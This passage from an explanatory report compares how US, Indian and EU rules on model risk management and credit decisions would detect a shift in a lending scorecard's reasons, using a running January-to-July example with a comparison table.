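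The attached text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three main parts of validation from SR 11-7. A review of conceptual soundness examines a model's design and assumptions. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. Interpretability appears only under conceptual soundness, where the agencies say "interpretability measures" may be more practical than a review of theory for some models. They don't ask banks to repeat such measures and compare the results over time, so a bank could follow the guidance closely and still miss June's change.

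The guidance is also not binding. The agencies say that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices resulting from poor model management. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it might not cover a scorecard with hand-picked points, but it would cover one fitted to past repayments.

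A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as new and rapidly evolving. The exclusion would probably cover the language model that reads applicants' letters, although its reasons are harder to monitor than a scorecard's. The bank must decide on suitable controls under its general risk management. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the agencies were still planning a request for information on these systems in July 2026.

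The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (24 June 2026) goes further. It covers all AI, including generative models, and defines a model broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that sets lending rates. Under the draft, lenders should monitor every deployed model against its intended outcomes. For AI models, they should also monitor data drift and concept drift, set thresholds for explainability, test behaviour under manipulation, and have people periodically review decisions for anomalies.

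Under one paragraph of the draft, lenders should ensure that AI models "do not rely on spurious correlations or unintended relationships". This comes close to a call for monitoring reasons, because lenders cannot do it without examining what their models depend on. But the draft doesn't specify how or how often to check, and a switch from one legitimate factor to another, such as from income to employment, might not count as spurious.

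The draft also calls for a documented impact assessment before any change to a model, and for new validation and approval if the change is material. Each lender defines "material" for itself. If a lender defines it by the change in accuracy or approval rate, July's scorecard counts as a minor update, because it approves the same 60 people. If the lender uses the distance between the two versions' attributions instead, the update needs approval. The Reserve Bank of India (2026) took comments on the draft until 24 July 2026, and the final text may differ.

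| Rule | Outcomes | Inputs | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, denial notices | No | No | For each refused applicant, with no comparison over time |
| Regulation B, scoring systems that use age | Delinquency by score band, as one option | Stability of the applicant population, as another | No |
| SR 26-2 | Yes | Changes in clients and data, as part of monitoring performance | Optional measures during validation |
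| Reserve Bank of India draft | Yes | Data drift and concept drift, for AI models | Explainability and no spurious correlations, for AI models |

### One applicant's explanation and a change across many

European law also gives individuals a right to an explanation. In Dun and Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that a person in this position can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be.

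A lender can meet this standard for every applicant without anyone noticing that the reasons for its decisions have changed. In January, each of the 40 refused applicants would have passed with five more points for either income or employment. The same was true in June. An explanation of what would have changed the result would therefore be correct and identical in both months, even though the factor that separated approved from refused applicants had switched. The explanation would change in July, because extra income no longer helps. This kind of explanation depends on the scorecard, so it can reveal a new model but not a new mix of applicants. To detect June's change, the lender has to compare the points of approved and refused applicants across both months, which no single applicant can do.
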